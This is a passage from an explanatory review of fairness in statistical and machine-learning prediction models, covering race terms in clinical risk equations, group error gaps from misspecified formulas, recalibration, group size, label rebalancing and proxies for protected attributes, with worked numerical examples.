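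There is less evidence from outside the United States. Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026), in *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, followed 1,167 adults with moderate kidney disease at six English centres. The refitted race-free creatinine equation was less accurate for Black than for white participants, judged by the share of estimates within 30 per cent of the measured rate. Yet dropping the race term from the older equations did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black participants. Only 60 participants were Black, which Lamb and colleagues stress was too few to settle the question. Their measure also counts large errors in both directions, so it can stay the same while the average error changes.

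### Cancer risk with and without race

Removing race had a larger practical effect on lung cancer screening. In *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer*, Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023) studied an American model that estimates how many days of life a current or former smoker would gain from scans. The model combines a person's risk of dying of lung cancer with their life expectancy. The original model assigns African Americans a 48 per cent higher rate of lung cancer death than white people with the same recorded smoking history and other risk factors.

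Landy and colleagues refitted the cancer part without race on 39,180 people, 86 per cent of them white, and checked it on 28,232 others. For African Americans, the ratio of expected to observed deaths fell from 1.03 to 0.72, so the new model predicted 28 per cent fewer deaths than occurred. For white people, the ratio moved only from 0.92 to 0.93. This illustrates the cancellation rule, by which the error for a group that makes up most of the data hardly changes. The model's ability to rank people by risk also hardly changed, so a check of overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The evidence is limited, since the 0.72 figure rests on 98 deaths and has a confidence interval of 0.52 to 1.00.

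With race removed from both parts of the model and a threshold of 16.2 days of life gained, 39 per cent fewer African Americans would qualify for screening, while roughly twice as many Hispanic Americans and 73 per cent more Asian Americans would qualify. The original model estimates that those losing eligibility would have gained an average of 18.5 days of life from screening, compared with about 14 for the newly eligible Hispanic and Asian Americans. This comparison assumes that the original model is right for every group, which Landy and colleagues name as their main limitation.

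For colorectal cancer, the benefit of including race was less clear. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, used the records of 4,230 patients of a Californian health system to predict whether the cancer would return within three years of surveillance. The cancer returned in 13.8 per cent of Black patients and 9.5 per cent of white patients. On held-out data, the model without race had a calibration slope of 1.00 overall, which is ideal, but 1.51 for Black patients. A slope above 1 means that predictions are too close together, and here the model overstated the risk of low-risk Black patients and understated that of high-risk ones. Adding race, with an effect that could vary by cancer stage, reduced their slope to 1.09.

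The same change made things worse on other measures. At a risk threshold of 5 per cent, the gap in false positive rates between the best and worst groups grew from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. The estimated net benefit of using the model, which weighs recurrences caught against false alarms, rose for Asian and Hispanic patients but fell for Black and white patients, so better calibration in a group did not always mean better decisions for it.

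Sometimes adding race changes nothing. In *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, de Hond, van Buchem and colleagues (2024) predicted which of 16,159 patients would receive a diagnosis of depression within a month of starting cancer treatment. With or without race, their best model scored 0.74 at telling cases from non-cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding race did not improve calibration either. The model underestimated the risk of Black patients and overestimated that of Asian patients. But fewer than 20 Black patients in the dataset had a diagnosis, too few to estimate a race effect well or to tell whether adding race had helped.

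### No gap despite a wrong formula

Correct specification is enough to remove the gap, given group-sufficient features, but a model can also have no gap while being wrong. The simplest way is to add a *group indicator*, an input that is 1 for protected people and 0 for everyone else. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every input, so the fitted model satisfies two equations:

- The errors of all the people in the training data add up to zero.
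- The errors of the protected people in the training data add up to zero.

The errors of the remaining people must then also add up to zero, so both groups have an average error of zero. Logistic regression, the usual way of fitting a logit model, satisfies the same equations, with the predicted probability as Ŷ. All of this holds whether or not the formula is right. A probit model satisfies the equations only approximately.

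Consider again the first lender's straight line, which had a gap of $400. If the lender keeps the line and adds a group indicator, least squares gives:

| Debt, in years of income | Average loss, either group | Prediction, protected | Prediction, other | Error, protected | Error, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$649 | −$237 | −$649 | −$237 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,392 | $1,804 | +$392 | +$804 |
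| 2 | $4,000 | $3,433 | $3,845 | −$567 | −$155 |

The errors in each group average zero when weighted by the number of borrowers at each level of debt, so the gap is gone. But the predictions are still wrong at every level of debt, and the model now predicts $412 less in losses for a protected borrower than for a borrower in the other group with the same debt, although their true average losses are equal. The indicator offsets the difference in average error that the formula's wrong shape caused between the groups. Adding a squared term, as in the first section, removes the gap without treating the two groups differently.

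The guarantee covers only the data used for fitting, so the kidney equation with a race term could be unbiased there and biased elsewhere. Many modern methods don't provide the guarantee at all. De Hond and colleagues used a form of logistic regression called LASSO, which shrinks the weights on inputs towards zero and drops some of them. Sex was among the inputs, yet the model underestimated risk for women and overestimated it for men in the test data. Shrinkage may partly explain this, as may chance differences between the training and test data.

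### Correcting predictions group by group

A modeller who can't change the formula can correct its output. In the earlier version of the lender's data, protected borrowers lose $500 more than others with the same debt, and a model based on debt alone has an average error of −$270 for protected borrowers and +$135 for everyone else. Adding $270 to every protected borrower's prediction and subtracting $135 from everyone else's removes the gap, but it doesn't make the individual predictions right. A protected borrower with no debt would now have a predicted loss of $320, while the average loss for protected borrowers with no debt is $500.

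*Recalibration by group* goes further by replacing each score, within each group, with the average outcome among the members who received it. In this example, each score corresponds to one level of debt, so recalibration recovers the true averages, including the $500. When group members with different features share a score, recalibration can make it right only on average across them.

*Multicalibration* extends this to many groups at once, including overlapping ones such as women, older people and older women. A typical algorithm searches for a group and a range of scores where the predictions are off on average, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no large error. Multicalibration is stricter than multiaccuracy because it checks each range of scores separately.

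All of these methods require group membership data, at least when fitting the correction, and enough outcomes in each group to tell a real error from chance. Recalibration by group also requires each new person's group. All of the methods need accurate labels too. Mhasawade and colleagues point out that if the recorded label misstates the outcome differently in each group, fitting each group's labels more closely can directly introduce unfairness with respect to the true outcome.

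Whether such corrections are worthwhile depends on the case. On the Adult data, ordinary logistic regression was already nearly calibrated for each group. In the depression study, the predictions were not calibrated for each group, even though de Hond and colleagues had recalibrated them for the whole population, and they suggest recalibrating within groups as a next step. But when Khor and colleagues fitted a separate model for each racial group, calibration was worse than with a single model that included race, probably because the smaller groups had too few patients.

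### Whether to use race as an input

Many doctors and medical societies have called for removing race from clinical formulas. Inker and colleagues write that race is a social category, and that using it as a biological one ignores the diversity within racial groups and may contribute to racism in medicine. Khor and colleagues also worry that doctors will judge individuals by their group's average. A more practical objection is that the kidney equation's race term raised Black patients' estimated kidney function, which could delay diagnosis and treatment.

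Defenders of race terms reply that leaving race out does not make a model neutral. Landy and colleagues argue that a model fitted mostly to white people without race mostly describes white people's risks, and the screening results suggest whom that would harm. They regard race as often a marker for unrecorded causes. African Americans, for instance, smoke more menthol cigarettes and in one study inhaled 30 per cent more nicotine per cigarette, so the same number of cigarettes can mean greater exposure. On this view, using a race term doesn't require believing that race itself causes cancer.

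A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that all American laboratories switch immediately to the refitted creatinine equation, which omits the race term. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, reports that the task force weighed accuracy alongside other matters, such as the consequences for care and ease of adoption. Judged only by the group error gap, the refitted equation is worse, with a gap of −7.6 rather than +3.2 in Inker and colleagues' validation data. But overestimating and underestimating kidney function have different consequences. Underestimating Black patients' kidney function may lead to earlier treatment, though Inker and colleagues warn that it may also lead to overdiagnosis and keep patients from drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys.

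Yan and colleagues defend the change by arguing that creatinine estimates are so imprecise for individuals that the race term matters little by comparison. This is a good reason not to trust a single estimate too much, but a weak argument about bias. Individual errors in both directions largely cancel over thousands of patients, but an error that is always in the same direction for one group does not.

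Much of the disagreement is about what a fair model should do. Khor and colleagues distinguish treating patients with the same clinical features alike, which favours leaving race out, from giving disadvantaged groups what they need to reach equally good health, which can favour including it. Landy and colleagues propose a compromise for screening. Their model uses race to estimate the risk of lung cancer. For patients who aren't white, it calculates life expectancy both with their own race and as if they were white, then uses the higher figure, so nobody loses a scan because their group dies younger. In their data, this raised African American eligibility by 13 per cent without reducing anyone else's.

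The most convincing solution is to measure the variable that race was standing in for, because that removes the gap without sorting patients by race. Cystatin C partly does this for kidney function. But this approach isn't always feasible. Lamb and colleagues estimated that a cystatin C test costs about £3.80, compared with £0.43 for creatinine, and found that one manufacturer's test gave results about 12 per cent too high. For lung cancer, Landy and colleagues consider many of the relevant exposures still impractical to include in prediction models.

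## When group size and label imbalance matter after all

With the right formula, group-sufficient features and unlimited data, a model has no group error gap, whatever the sizes of the groups. But lenders and hospitals often have to use simplified formulas and a few thousand records, and either a wrong formula or too little data can make the errors depend on group size. Label imbalance, where one outcome is rare, does less harm than a common method of correcting for it.

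### A straight line through a curve

Suppose that the outcome is exactly x², with no noise. Half of the protected group has x = 0 and half has x = 3, while the other group is split between x = 1 and x = 2. Anyone who knows x therefore knows the group with certainty, but the same rule holds for everyone. A modeller fits a straight line by least squares, first with groups of equal size and then with nine people in the other group for every protected person:

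| x | Group | Outcome | Prediction, equal sizes | Error | Prediction, 90/10 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Protected | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| 1 | Other | 1 | 2 | +1 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | Other | 4 | 5 | +1 | 4.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | Protected | 9 | 8 | −1 | 7.2 | −1.8 |

The line 3x would fit the protected group perfectly, as 3x − 2 would the other group. Least squares gives 3x − 1 when the groups are equal in size and 3x − 1.8 when the other group has 90 per cent of the people. This change increases the size of the protected group's error from 1 to 1.8 and reduces the other group's from 1 to 0.2, but the gap between the groups' errors stays at −2. If the modeller adds a squared term, every error is zero whatever the group sizes, even though x still reveals group membership completely.

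One can also treat x² as a missing variable. The formula from the previous section then gives the gap. Both groups have an average x of 1.5, so x alone predicts no difference between them. But the average of x² is 4.5 in the protected group and 2.5 in the other, a difference of 2 that the line misses.

The gap can change when the group sizes change. If a line has the wrong shape for the data, its slope depends on where most people's x values lie, and a new slope changes the gap if the groups differ in their average x. For the first lender's straight line, the gap would be $393 if protected borrowers were a tenth of the total, $410 if they were half and about $470 if they were nine tenths.

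### Whether equal sizes are the worst case

Fu and colleagues call equal group sizes the worst case, although the previous section showed that equal sizes make the larger of the two groups' errors as small as it can be for a given gap. They take the term from a 2019 paper on fair regression, in which Agarwal and colleagues look for models that keep every group's loss below a limit. Fu and colleagues call a solution the worst case if every group reaches the maximum loss at once. In the x² example, equal groups fit this description because their errors are +1 and −1, whereas with a 90/10 split only the protected group has the maximum error.

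Equal group sizes are the worst case on one other measure, the average size of the group error across all people. This average is 1 for equal groups but 0.36 for a 90/10 split, where nine in ten people belong to the group with the smaller error.

Fu and colleagues' simulation includes a straight line fitted to a curved relation, but the figures they report do not follow from their stated settings. The outcome is −2 + X₁ + X₂ + X₁² + X₂² − X₁X₂ plus noise, and the line uses both features. Under these settings, the average outcome is 11.5 in the protected group and 2.5 in the other, a difference of 9. Least squares gives X₂ a weight of 4.5. The groups differ by 2 in their average X₂ and not at all in their average X₁, so their average predictions also differ by 9 and the gap should be zero. Fu and colleagues report a gap of 0.752 in absolute value. With 10,000 people in each group, chance would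 typically produce a gap of about 0.05, far too small to explain the reported one.

This row is the paper's only numerical evidence on a wrong formula with no missing variable, and one can't rely on it. The underlying claim is still right, as the x² example shows. The same settings also provide a better test of the "worst case" than the paper's own figures, because the gap at other group sizes is easy to work out:

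| Share of people in the protected group | Weight on X₂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | −2.4 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | +1.6 |

In this example, equal group sizes happen to be the best case because of the numbers chosen. A modeller who tested this line only on equal groups would conclude that it was unbiased, but it would underpredict badly for a small protected group.

### Splitting a group's error into parts

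The second reason why group size matters is that data are limited. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's average squared error into three parts, and Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, apply the same split to medicine:

average squared error in a group = squared estimator bias + variance + irreducible error

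The first two parts describe what would happen if we trained the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. The *estimator bias* for a person is the difference between the average of these models' predictions and the best possible prediction for that person. The *variance* is how much the predictions differ from one training sample to the next. The *irreducible error*, which a later section covers, is the error that would remain even with the best possible predictions. As Petersen and colleagues point out, a group's share of the training data can affect the estimator bias and the variance but never the irreducible error.

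In the x² example, all of the error is estimator bias. The squared bias is 1 in both groups when they are equal in size. With a 90/10 split, it is 3.24 for the smaller, protected group and 0.04 for the other. With the right formula and group-sufficient features, least squares has no estimator bias at any sample size, so group size can affect only the variance.

Estimator bias can make a model overpredict for the same group every time someone trains it. Variance produces a group error gap that is as likely to favour one group as the other and averages out over many training samples. But a lender trains on one sample, and the resulting gap affects its customers until it retrains.

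Chen and colleagues show that the error in yes-or-no predictions still splits into the same three parts, but variance reduces the error in cases the typical model gets wrong. This is because variation between training samples sometimes corrects the mistake.

One study estimates the role of sample size by training a model on increasing numbers of records and fitting a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ to each group's error, where n is the number of records. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The study used the Adult income data to predict who earned more than $50,000, without using sex as a feature. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the difference between men and women in the false negative rate, the share of actual high earners whom the model misses, fell by 40 per cent. Even with unlimited records of the same kind,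 the study estimates that a difference of about 4 percentage points would remain, along with a difference of 8 points in the false positive rate.

Group size was a poor guide to accuracy in their second dataset, the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients, which the model used to predict who would die in hospital. White patients made up 71 per cent of the data, but the model had the lowest error for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4 per cent. Base rates don't explain the differences in error either. The model's error rates for Hispanic and Black patients were very different, although similar shares of the two groups died (10.3 and 10.9 per cent).

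### How much data a small group needs

The maximum likelihood theorem by Ge and colleagues, mentioned earlier, also gives a rate at which the error shrinks. They do not discuss demographic groups, but the theorem applies to such groups if we treat a small group in the training population as the new population on which the model is used.

Their bound on the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the true model, is proportional to

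Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

up to a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are *Fisher information* matrices, which measure how much a typical record from each population reveals about the coefficients. The inverse of I_S reflects how uncertain the coefficients are after training. I_T reflects how much that uncertainty matters for predictions in the group. The trace, Tr, adds up the result over all coefficients.

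Linear regression makes this more concrete. Suppose there are d independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the training population. In the small group, they have a variance of σ² and their means are shifted by amounts whose squares add up to |α|². The trace is then |α|² + σ²d. Take a model with 20 features:

| Small group's features | Trace | Records needed, relative to the training population |
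|---|---|---|
| Same means, same spread | 20 | 1 × |
| Same means, half the variance | 10 | 0.5 × |
| One standard deviation away on 5 features | 25 | 1.25 × |
| Two standard deviations away on all 20 | 100 | 5 × |

The formula depends on how far the group's features are from those that the training data cover well, not on the group's share of the population. The n in the formula counts training records from all groups, because they all provide information about the same coefficients. Even a group with no records in the training data would eventually get accurate predictions, though records from the group itself would usually help more because they cover the right range of features.

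In the same setup, chance could produce a gap because a group's average error varies around zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average error has a standard deviation of about |α|/√n. With 10,000 records, that is about 0.09 for the last group in the table.

No other method can do much better than maximum likelihood here, so if a well-specified model is inaccurate for a small group, more data will help that group more than a different fitting method. Giving the group's records extra weight can make the estimates less precise. If the formula is wrong, extra weight changes the result but may only shift error from one group to the other. In the 90/10 version of the x² example, counting each protected person nine times returns the errors to −1 and +1 but leaves the gap at −2.

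The bound holds only once there are enough records, and the number required grows quickly with the number of features. *Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2022) analyses mathematically the case where records are scarce relative to features. In its model, a linear classifier learns from two groups and can be much less accurate for the smaller one even when both follow the same linear rule, especially if one group has more positive labels and the data are scarce. Equal numbers solve the problem only if the groups are otherwise alike. A more varied group needs more records, and a tightly clustered group with a tenth of the data can have the higher accuracy. This agrees with the second row of the table, where a less varied group needs half the data.

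Training a separate model for each group avoids the compromise between the groups but gives each model fewer records. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that this tended to reduce accuracy for the smaller group when the two groups' rules were similar. When Chen and colleagues tried it on real data, error rates rose for both groups.

Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, derive a rule for a model with one feature and a cut-off. The groups have equal expected accuracy only if their numbers of records are proportional to the variances of their label noise. A group whose label noise has twice the standard deviation of another's would need four times as many records, so a dataset that mirrors the population may not give equal accuracy.

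Their experiments suggest that the choice of model can matter more than the mix of groups. On the Adult data, they varied a group's share of the training set in steps of five percentage points, which had little effect on accuracy for either group except at 0 and 100 per cent. Allowing the model more and deeper decision trees generally narrowed the differences between groups and, up to a point, improved overall accuracy. We would expect this if much of the problem was estimator bias from too simple a formula.

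### Rare outcomes and rebalanced labels

"Label imbalance" can mean that one group has more positive outcomes than another, or that positive outcomes are rare in the data as a whole. A correctly specified model handles both. But modellers often worry that a model will fail to predict a rare outcome, so they train it on equal numbers of positive and negative cases. This *rebalancing* changes the predicted risks.

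If a share π of people have the outcome, keeping all of them and an equal number of the others multiplies everyone's odds of the outcome by (1 − π)/π. For an outcome with a base rate of 4.6 per cent, the factor is 20.7. A model that is exactly right for the rebalanced data would then predict:

| True risk | Predicted risk | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 29.7% | +27.7 |
| 4.4% | 48.8% | +44.4 |
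| 8.9% | 67.0% | +58.1 |

The errors differ because the same change in odds has a different effect at each level of risk. If everyone in one group had a risk of 4.4 per cent and everyone in another 8.9 per cent, rebalancing alone would make the errors for the two groups differ by about 14 percentage points. The modeller can correct this by dividing the predicted odds by the factor by which rebalancing multiplied them, which in a logit model changes only the constant term. Rebalancing doesn't change how a correct model ranks people, so it makes no difference to a clinic that contacts the hundred patients at highest risk.

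*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the University of California, Davis, health system built to predict which patients would visit an emergency department or have an unplanned hospital stay within a year, so that care managers could contact them early. Among the 114,311 patients in the evaluation, 2.2 per cent had an emergency visit and 4.6 per cent had a hospital stay. The 4.4 and 8.9 per cent in the table are the rates of hospital stays for white and Black patients. The developers had trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without such events, and Gupta and colleagues report that this made its predicted risks much too high.

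The inflated risks also made it harder to compare the groups. At the same predicted risk, the odds of a hospital stay were roughly 14 per cent higher for Black and Hispanic patients than for white patients, so the model underestimated their risk relative to white patients' risk. Yet because it overestimated everyone's risk, its predictions for Black and Hispanic patients were closer to what happened, and Gupta and colleagues describe them as slightly better calibrated. Rebalancing can't have caused the difference in odds, because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. An auditor would do better to undo the rebalancing before comparing the groups.

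Gupta and colleagues attribute the underprediction for multiracial patients and for Asian American and Pacific Islander patients to the small size and diversity of these groups, but they report no test of this. Size is a doubtful explanation for the second group, which had 15,172 patients in the evaluation, more than twice the number of Black patients (6,207). Retraining the model with different numbers of patients from this group would show whether size was the problem.

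### Removing a group from the training data

Few experiments have directly compared group size with other possible causes of unequal results. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest of those discussed here, which used seven public datasets, five tabular and two of medical images. One dataset was used for two protected attributes, so there were eight comparisons.

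They introduced three problems into the training data and left the test data unchanged. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's records to create underrepresentation, and changed some of that group's positive labels to negative to create label bias. The third problem was proxies, whose strength they measured by how well a model could predict group membership from the other features. They varied proxy strength mainly by deleting the strongest proxies one at a time. They repeated each experiment ten times.

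Their main measure was the difference between the groups in the *true positive rate*, the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model correctly identifies. This is not the group error gap, and it can be large even for a correctly specified model. For the question of group size, the change from the first column of figures matters more than the starting level. The table gives their results for logistic regression on the tabular data and for neural networks on the images:

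| Dataset and attribute | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult income, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS reoffending, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Community crime, race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
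| Folktables employment, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Proxy strength is the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 means chance and 1 means the model separates the groups perfectly.

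Removing 80 per cent of the disadvantaged group changed the difference by at most 0.03 in any comparison. Even removing the whole group usually had little effect. The difference grew significantly only for women in the Adult and X-ray data, and it shrank for unmarried people in the Adult data. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field has overemphasised underrepresentation in training data. Their figures mostly support this, although the increase from 0.08 to 0.21 for women in the Adult data is not negligible.

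The theory above suggests why the effect is usually small. If the features relate to the outcome in much the same way in both groups, a model can learn the relation from either group. The tabular models were also simple, so they needed fewer records than a large neural network would.

False labels had a larger effect. In the Adult data, relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners increased the difference as much as removing all women. A model fitted to such records learns the false pattern along with the true one.

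The damage was greatest where the proxies were strong. When all the disadvantaged group's positive labels were changed, the difference was at least 0.48 in the four comparisons with a proxy strength above 0.9, and at most 0.15 in the two below 0.7. There were only eight comparisons, and the datasets differ in many other ways, so the deletion experiments, which changed the proxies within a single dataset, are better evidence. In the Adult data, false labels had a smaller effect each time Ceccon and colleagues deleted a strong proxy. A model can use strong proxies to apply the false pattern to the disadvantaged group alone. If the proxies are weak, it tends to spread the error over everyone, and in the Folktables data the true positive rate fell in both groups.

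Ceccon and colleagues also argue that when a fifth of a group's positive labels are false, leaving the group out of the training data may be better for its members, but the evidence for this is thin. Leaving the group out reduced the difference in six of the eight comparisons, but the reduction was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for marital status. They warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. When good records from a disadvantaged group are scarce, they recommend using those records first for testing models rather than for training.

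### Where representation mattered

The best-known evidence that group size matters is a 2020 study of chest X-rays by Larrazabal and colleagues. As Petersen and colleagues describe it, neural networks were better at recognising diseases in women or men when the training data contained more patients of that sex.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Chest X-rays were one of the two cases in which Ceccon and colleagues also found a significant increase when they removed women from the training data, though it was only 5 percentage points. The effect sizes aren't directly comparable, because Ceccon and colleagues measured true positive rates at a cut-off, whereas Larrazabal and colleagues measured how well the networks distinguished sick patients from healthy ones.

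The networks in the X-ray study were probably flexible enough to fit both sexes. A network can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, so it could in principle learn a different rule for each. Predictions for the minority were still worse, which Petersen and colleagues find unsurprising because training does not necessarily find the best rule, even when the network can represent it. Training minimises the average error over all patients, to which the majority contributes most, and it works by small local improvements that may stop short of the best solution. When the minority's images look different, the majority's records also do less to improve a very flexible model's predictions for the minority, so the variance of those predictions stays high.

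This explanation is plausible, but it is based on comparisons between studies, not on an experiment that isolates each cause. It still limits how far one can rely on the view that large models are approximately well specified, because a model may be able to represent the right rule but not learn it from the available data.

Petersen and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how much the groups differ. In their earlier study, which used brain scans to detect Alzheimer's disease, the share of women in the training data had only a weak effect. Male and female brain scans are more alike than male and female chest X-rays, particularly after software has aligned the scans to a standard brain, as in that study. Replacing some of the men with women slightly improved predictions for men as well as women. Petersen and colleagues think this can happen when the same rule suits both groups but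 one group's data are noisier, because the model then learns more from each record in the less noisy group.

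## Whether features that reveal group membership cause unfairness

Ceccon and colleagues found that false labels did the most damage when the features revealed group membership, yet Fu and colleagues proved that such features need not cause any error. Both can be right, because warnings about redundant encoding mix three claims:

- Deleting the protected attribute does not hide it, since other features still reveal it.
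- When the labels record past discrimination, a model can use proxies to repeat it.
- Correlation between the features and the protected attribute produces error by itself.

The proof refutes only the claim about correlation and error. Fu and colleagues cite no source for the "common belief" they correct. Four of the best-known works on redundant encoding argue for one of the other claims instead.

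### What the early papers argued

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, studied classification rules, the if-then statements that software extracts from records. They showed that removing every discriminatory attribute does not guarantee fair rules if someone can combine the rules with background knowledge. In *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (2010), they used census data as background knowledge to uncover indirect discrimination. If a bank's rule refuses loans in a district where the census shows that nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, it excludes that group almost as effectively as a rule that names it. This is *redlining*, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods, usually because their residents are poor or not white.

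In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) included "discrimination based on redundant encoding" in a catalogue of evils, describing it as replacing an explicit test for group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. They point out that deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a Facebook profile would almost certainly not hide that a man is gay, because an earlier study had inferred this from the preferences of his male friends. They add that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists. This is relevant to Fu and colleagues, who assume a modeller who only wants accurate predictions, whereas some of the evils in the catalogue are deliberate. Dwork and colleagues propose requiring similar treatment for people who are similar with respect to the task, with a regulator or civil rights organisation perhaps defining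 similarity.

Legal scholars focus more on labels. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) examined how data mining can discriminate without anyone intending it. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had summarised the argument for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission a year earlier. One of Barocas and Selbst's examples is an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges. A model trained on those decisions may learn to reject such graduates too, without receiving any applicant's sex.

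Barocas and Selbst separately object that proxies that predict well are "too accurate", because they reflect how unevenly society has distributed the traits that employers want. Evolv, a company that predicted how soon employees would quit, found that distance from home to work was one of the best predictors. It dropped the feature because neighbourhoods are racially segregated, though other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst's objection is about unequal opportunity and would apply even if every prediction were perfect.

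Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), whose *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* made the term "redundant encodings" familiar in machine learning, reject the idea that correlation with a protected attribute is enough for discrimination. They say that merely ignoring protected attributes is ineffective because other features can encode them, a point they credit to Pedreschi and colleagues. But when the outcome itself is correlated with group membership, a perfect prediction is too, and they write that such a prediction "can hardly be considered discriminatory".

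### How much the features reveal

*How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) tested the common theoretical argument that many weak clues add up, so that a model with enough features can infer race almost with certainty. The study used the health records of 5.2 million American primary-care patients. Adding more than 1,000 features, including diagnoses, allergies, vital signs and insurance plans, to a model that already used names and addresses improved its predictions of race very little, and the predictions remained noisy.

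The theoretical argument assumes that each feature contributes independent information, whereas real features overlap. But the study measured only what medical records add to names and addresses, which many lenders already have, so it does not show that medical records reveal little on their own. Cheng and colleagues also cite research in which models could often tell from doctors' notes whether a patient was Black or white, although more than 40 physicians could not.

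They mention a second definition of redundant encoding, under which adding the protected attribute would not change the predictions of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means the features are group-sufficient. Redundant encoding in this sense therefore guarantees a gap of zero for a correctly specified model, although the term usually suggests the opposite.

### What the proof leaves standing

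Fu and colleagues' proof is compatible with the claim that deleting the protected attribute does not hide it. In the x² example of the previous section, x revealed group membership with certainty, yet the correct curve had no error. The proof also does not rule out that a model repeats past discrimination, because Fu and colleagues assume accurate labels. If Barocas and Selbst's employer fitted a correctly specified model to its past decisions, the model would predict those decisions with no gap in error between groups, and so would reproduce the prejudice in them.

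The belief about correlation is also partly true. If the features are group-sufficient and have the same distribution in both groups, any formula, however wrong, has a gap of zero, because both groups have the same average prediction and the same average outcome. Under group-sufficiency, then, a gap can arise only if the groups' features are distributed differently and the formula is wrong. Both conditions held for the lender's straight line.

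### When group membership itself shifts the outcome

If the features are not group-sufficient, a stronger correlation can even reduce the gap. Suppose that group membership changes the outcome by an amount d at every value of the feature:

Y = b₀ + b₁X + dA + ε

The modeller deletes A and fits a line in X alone, so A is now an omitted variable, and the earlier formula τ = b₂ × (k × D₁ − D₂) applies. Its terms become:

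- b₂ = d, the effect of the missing variable.
- D₂ = 1, because A is 1 for everyone in the protected group and 0 for everyone else.
- k = Cov(X, A) / Var(X), as before.
- D₁ = Cov(X, A) / Var(A), which for a yes-or-no attribute equals the difference between the groups' average X.

The product k × D₁ is Cov(X, A)² / (Var(X) × Var(A)). This is r², the square of the correlation between the feature and group membership, and so

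τ = −d(1 − r²)

This conclusion follows directly from Fu and colleagues' formula, though they do not draw it. With several features, r² is the share of the variance in A that they explain together. In the earlier example where protected borrowers lost $500 more than others with the same debt, debt and its square explain 19 per cent of that variance. The formula gives −$500 × 0.81 = −$405, the same gap as before.

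The $500 that disappears from the error does not disappear altogether. When a modeller deletes A, the weight on X changes from b₁ to b₁ + dk, and the difference between the groups' average predictions grows by d × r²:

| Correlation r | Group error gap | Part of the $500 that enters the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$500 | $0 |
| 0.5 | −$375 | $125 |
| 0.9 | −$95 | $405 |
| 1 | $0 | $500 |

At a correlation of 1, X carries the same information as A, so deleting A has no effect on the predictions. Whether that is good depends on why the groups differ. If the $500 is a real loss whose cause nobody recorded, a strong proxy makes the predictions more accurate for both groups. If it is a penalty that prejudiced staff added to the records, the same proxy passes the penalty on to new applicants.

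### Paying people according to whom they resemble

Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, provides an example of a prejudiced record. In her imaginary society, employers pay a monthly salary of

1,000 + 100 × years of education − 500 × ethnicity

where ethnicity is 1 for immigrants and 0 for natives. A data scientist has records of five immigrants, who average 4 years of education, and five natives, who average 6.6. The data scientist deletes ethnicity, fits a line by least squares to recommend salaries, and gets

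602 + 128 × years of education

A year of education is really worth 100. The other 28 is the dk from the derivation, which arises because education is partly a sign of being native. Because the correlation is weak, with r² at about 0.15, most of the 500 remains in the errors. The gap is +427, so the model overpredicts immigrants' recorded pay relative to natives'.

The extra weight that the model gives education because it correlates with group membership affects individuals in both groups. If everybody received the same base salary plus 100 per year of education, and the overall average stayed the same, someone with one year of education would earn 850, but the fitted model recommends 730. A native with one year of education loses 120 for resembling the immigrants, while an immigrant with ten years gains 132 for resembling the natives.

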